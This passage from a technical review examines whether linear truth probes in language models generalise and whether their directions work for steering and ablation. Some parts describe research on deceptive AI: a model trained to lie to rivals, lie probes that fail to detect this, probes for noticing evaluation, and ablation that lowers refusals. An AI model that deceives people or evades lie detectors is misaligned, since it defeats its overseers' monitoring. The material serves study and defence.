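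Recovered accuracy, a simple measure of transfer, is the transferred probe's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a probe trained on the test domain. If they score 0.72 and 0.90, the transferred probe recovers 80%. The measure accounts for how accurate a probe can be in that domain, but it overstates transfer where the signal is weak. If the probe trained on the test domain scores 0.60, guessing recovers 83%. For balanced data, subtracting 0.5 from both accuracies before dividing corrects this, lowering the 80% to 55% and the 83% to 0%.

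*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) estimates how well a probe could do in a domain by training one on half of the domain's test data and scoring it on the other half. This "upper-bound probe" estimates what a linear probe can extract at one token, whereas Garg's ceiling concerns what can be known from the input. A transferred probe with more training data could score higher than the upper-bound probe.

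The number of domains also matters more than the number of sentences. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows this for mean-difference directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël presented the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording. Directions from different tasks in the same wording had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Across four models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, depending on the wording.

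Noël then estimated how reliably such scores compare one model with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. Adding test items would raise it to at most 0.021, while adding wordings could raise it to 0.54. These directions don't concern truth, but researchers build many truth directions in the same way, and even ten thousand city sentences from one template cover only one domain.

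### Separating truth from features that accompany it

A held-out domain can share a confound with the training domains, which makes good transfer weak evidence that a direction generalises. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear confound in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. Its tasks are answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

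A rule that labels all data-to-text answers, and no others, as hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.71. The two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector that reads the model's internal activity, had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75. Within single tasks, where the rule is useless, the first version fell to 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text answers. The model's activations also reveal the task perfectly, since only the data-to-text prompts contain a particular data format. Most of ReDeEP's apparent success on this model could therefore come from recognizing the task. On the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, ReDeEP did better within tasks, at 0.53 to 0.67, but its pooled score of 0.82 still greatly overstated that performance.

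Dubanowska and colleagues then trained or tuned several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Overall AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. However, other settings might have transferred better, because they mostly used the layers and settings that had worked best on the pooled RAGTruth data, where recognizing the task helps. They recommend comparing every detector with naive rules and simple linear probes, testing it on a different dataset, and checking that it respects logical rules such as negation.

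In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a game in which a model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so if a probe is trained only on ally examples, the labels can't determine which of the two it learns. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to one.

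Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the model's activations still contained the true bit. This probe had about twice as many examples and needed labelled lies, which someone monitoring a new model may not have. The prompt also states the true bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it.

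Another experiment shows that passing ordinary validation does not guarantee that a probe will generalise. Jayabahu compared a probe retrained for each of several prompts with one that stayed frozen. For one prompt, both probes correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally. On the same conversations with rivals, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

A test on single sentences should vary truth independently of each feature the probe might be tracking instead, and report the score for every combination. Negated sentences separate truth from polarity, and some also separate it from likelihood. Separating truth from common belief requires true claims that most people reject and false claims that most people accept. TruthfulQA is an obvious source of such claims, but some of its questions, such as "Are you conscious?", have no settled answer. The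 test should include only claims that the model classifies correctly when prompted, because otherwise the model's own errors may lower the probe's score.

Separating features in the training data can also work. Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier lie probes on data with personas that contradict the facts. Most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on the standard version, but many did much worse on a variant that removed cues linked to the persona, and some fell below chance. A new probe whose training examples included conflicting instructions reached 0.976. Because its training covered this kind of conflict, the result doesn't show how the probe would handle an unanticipated confound.

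### Comparing directions by the scores they give

The plain cosine between two probe directions is a poor guide to transfer. In the data of Azizian and colleagues, its correlation of 0.59 with transfer means that it accounts for only about a third of the variation ($R^2 = 0.35$). Ying and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.56 for the plain cosine and 0.98 for a version weighted by the covariance of the test data:

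$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two probe directions, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all activations in the test domain, true and false together. Plain cosine similarity weights every dimension equally. The activations Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions, so two probes can differ outside those directions with little effect on any score.

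A two-dimensional example shows how much the weighting can matter. Let $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (1, -2)$. Their plain cosine is $(1 - 4)/5 = -0.6$, so they seem to point in roughly opposite directions. Suppose that in one test domain the first coordinate has variance 36, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then

$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{36 - 4}{36 + 4} = 0.8$$

The probes differ only in the second coordinate, which barely varies, so they rank most items similarly. If the first coordinate has variance 4 in another domain, the weighted cosine is $(4 - 4)/(4 + 4) = 0$, so the same two probes give uncorrelated scores there.

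The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. This makes the $R^2$ of 0.98 less surprising. In each comparison, $b$ is the probe trained on the test domain, and it ranks that domain's items almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of $b$ will usually rank the items well too. In simulations with five kinds of data, Ying and colleagues found an $R^2$ of at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain one.

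The weighted cosine can't be used to predict transfer to a new domain, though. Computing $\Sigma$ requires activations from that domain and training $b$ requires labelled examples, and anyone who has both can measure the transfer directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for explaining results. When it is high and the plain cosine is low, the two directions rank the test items similarly, so the low plain cosine is no evidence that the model represents truth differently in the two domains. But the rankings could still be similar because both directions detect the same confound.

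### Intervention as a separate requirement

A direction could pass every test so far without affecting anything the model does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore treats use as a separate criterion from accuracy, logical coherence and uniformity across domains. A direction that detects truth reliably may be enough for monitoring, but a claim about how the model produces its output needs evidence that the model uses the direction.

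Evidence that a direction generalises has to come from changing the model's activations, because a probe's weights can't provide it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into many separate features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". That is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but the model's answer depended much less on the other 88.

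A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information in that direction. Other directions may carry the same information, so a researcher should train a new probe after the ablation to see whether truth is still readable.

### A verdict on one probe

Suppose a researcher claims to have found a universal truth direction in a model. The probe reads the full stop at layer 16, and its training set contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences about cities and animals. The researcher froze every choice before testing. The results, all invented, are AUROCs except where marked:

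| Test | Probe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New topic, chemical elements | 0.95 | Words alone: 0.53 |
| Random label for each country | 0.85 | Real labels: 0.99 |
| Two claims joined by "or" | 0.88 | Probe trained on them: 0.97 |
| Five-city counts | 0.58 | Probe trained on them: 0.82 |
| Negated translations | 0.93 | Ranking by plausibility: 0.10 |
| Unpopular truths against popular falsehoods | 0.30 | Model's own answers: 92% correct |
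| Answers changed by ablation | 2% | Random direction: 1% |

The wording doesn't explain the result on chemical elements. The control score of 0.85 is high, so the probe could have memorized labels for many countries, but this wouldn't help with sentences about elements. Plausibility doesn't explain it either, because ranking the negated translations by plausibility would put most in the wrong order.

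On claims joined by "or", the probe's advantage over guessing is 81% as large as that of a probe trained on such claims. On five-city counts, it is only 25% as large as that of a probe trained on those counts. Some information about the counts is readable at this layer, but mostly along another direction. The result on counts alone is enough to reject the claim that the direction is universal.

The results on misconceptions are a more serious problem, because the probe ranks a popular falsehood above an unpopular truth 70% of the time, although the model usually answers these questions correctly. The simplest explanation is that the probe mainly detects whether people commonly accept a claim. That would also explain its success on elements, joined claims and negated translations, where the commonly accepted claims are true. A probe trained on the misconceptions would not be a useful comparison,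 since it could succeed by learning that unpopular claims are true.

The ablation gives no evidence that the model relies on this direction, but it can't rule out that other directions carry the same information. The results support a much narrower claim, that at this token and layer the direction separates commonly accepted claims from rejected ones across the topics and sentence forms tested, except for claims that require counting. The direction might be good enough for sorting uncontroversial sentences once someone has tested a threshold on new topics.

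To find out whether a better direction exists, the researcher could add popular and unpopular claims to the training set, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each group. The new probe would then have to rank unpopular truths above popular falsehoods on a topic left out of training. If it did, common belief could not explain its success.

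## Steering a model with a probe's direction

We can use a probe's direction to detect truth or to steer a model. We can also ablate the direction to test whether the model depends on it. Detection works if the direction separates true statements from false ones. Steering works only if later layers respond when we push activations along the direction. Ablation changes the output only if the model relies on that part of the activation and can't get the same information elsewhere.

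The earlier example with the nuisance feature shows that the best direction for one of these uses can be worse for another. Truth moved only the first coordinate, by 2, and the best detector lay along (5, −4), which is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length 1. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Adding the detector's direction moves that coordinate by 0.78, while adding a mean-difference vector of the same length moves it by 1. The detector's direction also changes the second coordinate, which can only cause side effects. Ablating the detector's direction turns the true-false gap from (2, 0) into (0.78, 0.98), so 39% of the gap in the first coordinate still reaches the later layers.

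The result changes if the later layers also correct for the nuisance feature. Their weights might then lie along (5, −4) too, and steering along the detector's direction would have the stronger effect. We can't tell from a direction's accuracy which case applies, so we need experiments that change the model's activations.

### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues reported a 40% gap between how accurately probes judged answers to TruthfulQA and how accurately LLaMA-7B answered the questions itself. The comparison flatters the probes, since guessing between true and false is right half the time and guessing at an answer usually isn't. Still, it suggested that some of the model's information never reached its output. Their method for using that information has five steps:

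1. Join each question to a true or false answer and save the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train one linear probe per head and rank the heads by accuracy on held-out answers.
3. Keep the best heads, 48 of them in LLaMA-7B.
4. For each of these heads, compute a direction $\theta$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along it.
5. While the model writes an answer, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to each chosen head's output at every new token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

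The added vector never changes, so a researcher can write it permanently into the model's weights at almost no computational cost.

Since "I have no comment" counts as truthful, the main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%, and nearly all the answers remained informative. For Vicuna, a similar model, steering raised the score from 51.5% to 74.0%. The share of Vicuna's answers that were truthful rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%.

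In both cases, the directions came from one half of TruthfulQA and the test questions from the other half. With the same directions, LLaMA-7B also improved on other multiple-choice tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This is modest evidence that the effect isn't limited to the common misconceptions TruthfulQA tests. On TruthfulQA itself, the simpler method of putting example answers in the prompt reached 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering, when both could use only 5% of the questions. Combining the two reached 51.4%.

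Li and colleagues also compared several directions in LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each one separately. The last column gives the side effect on ordinary web text, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

| Direction | Strength $\alpha$ | Truthful × informative | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
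| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

They chose the mean difference for their other experiments. It gained nearly three times as much as the probe weights, but it also disturbed the model's other predictions more, so part of its advantage might come from a stronger push. We can roughly correct for this because, for small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength. If the gain grew in proportion to the strength, the probe weights would gain about 9 points at a divergence of 0.27, compared with 11.8 for the mean difference. The 9-point estimate is probably too high, because the search included a stronger push along the probe weights, which didn't give a better score.

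The pushes were also very large compared with natural differences between true and false answers. If both groups follow a bell curve, the best head's accuracy of 83.3% puts their averages about two standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. A push of 15 to 20 standard deviations is at least seven times that distance. The experiment therefore shows that the model responds to these directions when pushed hard, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model uses them without steering.

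### Turning a false statement into a true one

Marks and Tegmark tested a narrower kind of steering. Their prompt contained labelled examples followed by a new statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, which the model had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added a probe direction to the activations at the statement's last word and full stop, where their patching experiments had found information about whether the statement was true.

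They measured the result with the normalized indirect effect. Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. For false statements that the intervention should make the model call true,

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D^{*} - D^{-}}{D^{+} - D^{-}}$$

where $D^{-}$ is the value for false statements without steering, $D^{+}$ the value for true statements without steering, and $D^{*}$ the value for the false statements after the push. If false statements start at −0.4, true ones at 0.6, and steering moves the false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.7/1.0, or 0.7. A value of 0 means the push did nothing, and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did the real ones. To turn true statements into false ones, we swap the roles of the two groups.

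In the first version of the paper, from 2023, the effect of steering on false statements in LLaMA-13B ranged from 0.52 to 0.95, depending on the probing method and on whether the training data included negated sentences. Mean-difference directions generally changed the model's verdict more than the directions from logistic regression probes did. The two kinds of probe generalized about equally well, so their accuracy was a poor guide to how well their directions would steer the model.

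The directions came from sentences about cities and still worked on sentences about translations, which is better evidence of generality than a test within one topic. But the model only had to label a given statement as true or false. A direction that changes this label doesn't necessarily make the model's own answers more truthful, and the normalized indirect effect doesn't measure what else the steering changed.

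### Between the best detector and the mean difference

Comparisons of two fixed directions leave open whether something between them would steer better still. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

Here $d$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. A larger $\lambda$ brings the direction closer to $d$. They express $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, because activations differ widely in size between models. They tried 13 values from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, plus the mean difference itself.

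To compare the directions fairly, they steered with each one at the strength that produced the same small side effect. They measured this side effect as the average divergence between each model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 Wikipedia sentences. For truthfulness, the divergence was between 0.0013 and 0.0020, less than a hundredth of the 0.27 in the experiment on LLaMA-7B, though the two experiments used different texts.

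The steering effect was the change in the margin by which the log-probability of the correct TruthfulQA answer exceeded that of the most likely wrong answer. Steering along the mean difference raised this margin by 0.33 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.60 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.56 in Gemma-3-12B. An increase of 0.33 makes the correct answer about 39% more probable relative to the wrong one.

| Model | Best AUROC | Best detectors | Best steering directions | Steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$, relative to the mean difference |
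|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 |

The ranges include every direction whose score was within one standard error of the best. In all three models, the directions that steered best lay much closer to the mean difference than the directions that detected best did. The same was true for sentiment, tested by pushing the models towards positive words after the opening of a restaurant or shop review. The mean difference was a fairly poor detector, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89 across the two concepts.

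A simple calculation explains most of this. It assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the answer. In these models, the directions near the best detector had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They disturbed neutral text less, so the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but this was not enough to offset the low cosine. For truthfulness at $\lambda = \tau$, the calculation predicts relative effects of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.33 in the three models, in the same order as the table. It matches the general pattern but underestimates the effect in Gemma, where the mean difference seems to contain a large part that helps neither detection nor steering.

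Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 cases across both concepts, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detectors did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered the model. The two ranges overlapped in four of the 59 cases, which their rule allowed. The 60 cases also aren't independent, since they come from only three models and neighbouring layers have similar activations.

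The plain mean difference is not always the best choice. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. Much of that gain came from a mismatch in the texts. The directions came from longer extracts of reviews, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words of a review and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

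Matching the texts had the opposite result for truthfulness in Gemma. Removing an instruction from the original prompt reduced the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ then steered 1.30 times as well as the mean difference. Directions between $3\tau$ and $10\tau$ still steered best, so the best $\lambda$ was still larger for steering than for detection. But replacing the detector with the mean difference would have made the steering worse.

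The steering method also mattered. When the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, intermediate directions beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. That comparison is not quite fair because, for the intermediate directions, rotation intervened more strongly on the test questions than on neutral text. Where rotation could reach the side-effect budget, the best steering directions were again closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were.

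The main limitation for our question is that all the truthfulness directions came from TruthfulQA and all the tests used it too. A direction nearer the mean difference may steer the model better on TruthfulQA without being more general. A larger margin may also leave the model's choice unchanged, so we can't treat these effects as gains in accuracy. The detectors were computed with a formula rather than trained, so a logistic regression probe fitted to fewer sentences than dimensions might behave differently.

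### Does a general direction steer better?

A direction that works in every domain might seem the obvious one for making a model more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this with the general and domain-specific directions from their erasure procedure. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

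$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

They added each direction at layer 15 with a strength of −2 and recorded how this difference changed. On average, domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05, which made the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which made the correct answer about 7% less probable relative to the wrong one.

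The effects were largest where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering did almost nothing where the model preferred the wrong answer. The directions that helped did so mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that SimpleQA's factual questions resemble the data behind most of the domain-specific directions, while the general direction also had to separate sycophantic answers from honest ones. This fits the finding that the domain-specific sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. The second is that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

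In the earlier imaginary model with ten perpendicular truth directions, one per domain, the summed direction can detect truth in all ten domains, but a push of length 1 along it moves the activation by only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, along each of the ten. On factual questions, it would have about a third of the effect of the factual direction, and the rest of the push would go into the other nine directions. This explains why a direction that detects truth in every domain could have only a weak effect when used for steering, but not why the effect was negative. A negative effect would require some of the other directions, perhaps the one for sycophancy, to lower the preference for correct answers.

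The experiment is too limited to show that general directions steer badly. It used one model, one layer and one kind of question, which favours directions learned from facts. A test that mixed factual questions with attempts to make the model agree with a user would be fairer to the general direction. The researchers also applied every direction at the same strength, rather than at strengths that produced equal side effects. A strength of −2 pushes towards truth only if the direction points from true to false, so all the directions must point the same way before we can compare them. Because the effects are so small, tests with a random direction and at +2 would show whether the difference comes from steering towards truth or from steering at all.

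The general direction may also have failed because it consisted of the weights of a logistic regression probe, the kind of direction that steered poorly in LLaMA-7B. This can't be the whole explanation, since the domain-specific directions also came from probe weights. Still, a mean difference averaged over the domains might steer better, and trying it would be a fairer test of whether generality itself is the problem.

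### Removing the direction

Steering shows that pushing along a direction is enough to change the output, but not that the model needs that direction. Suppose a verdict depends on the sum of five separate signals, each differing by 1 between true and false statements. Steering by adding 5 to one signal reproduces the whole difference, but ablating that signal still leaves four-fifths of it.

*A necessity check for linear safety probes* found mixed results of this kind for two other behaviours, refusing a request and agreeing with the user. It compared two directions, the mean difference and the logistic regression weights. In Llama-3, removing either direction reduced refusals, but only removing the mean difference reduced agreement with the user. In Gemma-2, removing the mean difference raised refusals by 3 percentage points, while removing the logistic regression direction reduced them.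 In Mistral, removing the mean difference didn't reduce refusals, and the logistic regression direction failed at three of four training stages.

The mean difference is therefore not a safe default for ablation. In Gemma-2, the author first removed the strongest direction of variation within the two classes, then recalculated the mean difference. Ablating the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. The author suggests that the original direction mostly contained another feature that accompanied refusal in the data, so ablating it removed that feature and left the refusal feature in place. This is plausible, but the experiments cover only four model families, and nobody knows whether the same correction would help with truth.

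A persona experiment gives more direct evidence about truth directions. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) had Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models judged 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time to be true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores also shifted toward true, so the probes appeared to follow whatever the model was about to say.

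Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. The reduction should have been much larger if the answers depended on those directions. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 60%, a 13% reduction in that effect would leave the share at about 53%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

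Ghosh concludes that another feature, located where the model produces its answer, causes most of the change. He is confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes. The five-signal example suggests that other directions may instead carry the same information about what the persona believes. Retraining a probe after the ablation, as *Refit the Probe* recommends, would help separate these explanations. If the new probe can no longer identify which claims the persona accepts, but the model still affirms them, the case for a separate mechanism becomes much stronger.

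The claims also need a control, because a persona might make a model accept falsehoods in general. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares falsehoods that people believed in the persona's time with falsehoods on the same topics that they didn't believe. Both kinds are false today, so a difference between them reflects what the persona should believe rather than a general loss of accuracy.

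These findings don't contradict those of Marks and Tegmark, who did change the model's answers by steering along a probe's direction. Both results are possible because a direction can be one of several ways for the model to reach an answer. In that case it is useful for steering, but successful steering isn't evidence that the model normally relies on it.

### Choosing where to steer

The best layer for a probe can also be a poor place to steer. Sadeghi and Becker measured both at each of their ten layers. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the results included:

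| Layer | AUROC of the best detector | Steering effect of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

Detectors at layers 10 and 20 were almost equally accurate, but steering had seven times as much effect at layer 10. This ratio is approximate because each layer had its own limit on side effects. In the other two models, steering also had less effect in later layers, and its effect was largest near the middle (layer 14 of 32 in Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma).

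One possible reason is that by layer 20 the model has already used the truth information to choose an answer, and later layers mostly ignore the record that remains. Steering can still work at late layers, since the push towards positive words worked well at layer 28 of Llama. A researcher should therefore choose the steering layer by testing several on questions set aside for that purpose, rather than reusing the layer where the probe scores highest.

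The choice of tokens used to learn a direction also needs testing. Learning directions from several tokens can improve inference-time intervention, though this may be partly because it selects better attention heads.

### Choosing a direction and measuring its side effects

The mean difference is a better starting point than probe weights for a direction to add to the model's activations. With enough labelled data, a researcher can improve on it by trying several values of $\lambda$ and testing the best one on new questions. The mean difference still contains any confound in the training sentences. If the true sentences are all affirmative or all plausible, adding the mean difference may make the model's text more affirmative or more plausible instead of more accurate.

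Probe bias does the most damage when the probe's direction is used for steering. A probe that partly measures plausibility can still be a useful detector on data where plausible claims are usually true, but steering a model towards plausibility will make it write more claims that merely sound right, and users find those errors hardest to notice. Adding the direction raises the probe's score whether or not the answer has improved, so someone has to check the answers directly.

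Divergence on neutral text is a useful first measure of side effects, but it doesn't always reflect damage to the task. Sadeghi and Becker point out that two interventions that cause equal divergence on Wikipedia sentences may disrupt answers to questions by different amounts. When steering for truthfulness, a researcher should also count correct answers that became wrong and answers that became empty. Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment", so their combined score first rose and then fell. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect is an important control, because some answers change under almost any intervention.

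Another experiment by Sadeghi and Becker includes several of these checks. They asked their three models 4,000 factual questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and collected six answers to each. They then pushed the models along a mean-difference direction towards "unknown". Uncertain errors are wrong answers that a model rarely repeated, and confident errors are those it repeated at least four times in five. In both groups, none of the six answers was correct. The figures are changes in the share of questions the models declined to answer, in percentage points:

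| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering along the probe's direction turned many uncertain errors into admissions of ignorance, far more than steering along a random direction did. It had little effect on confident errors, which are arguably more dangerous, and it rarely produced the right answer. Among wrong answers where at least one of the other five attempts was correct, it corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction. This steering can make a model more cautious, but there is no sign that it helps the model retrieve facts.

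A probe can still help by identifying which questions to steer on. When the researchers steered only on questions that a probe flagged, the loss of correct answers fell from 7 points to 2 in Llama and from 3 to 0.8 in Qwen. Steering kept 65% of its benefit on uncertain errors in Llama and 84% in Qwen. With this method, the probe and the steering vector can be different directions, each chosen for its own task. But the probe wasn't always the best way to choose the questions. In Llama, a rule based only on the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer kept 90% of the benefit, though it lost slightly more correct answers.

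Detectors also seem to transfer between models more easily than steering vectors do. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models using neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own detectors had. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own vectors. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this share was smaller than the share the detectors kept. The two percentages measure different things, though, and part of the loss may come from the map. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. A direction borrowed from another model therefore needs a separate test of its steering effect, even if it detects truth almost as well as the target model's own probe.
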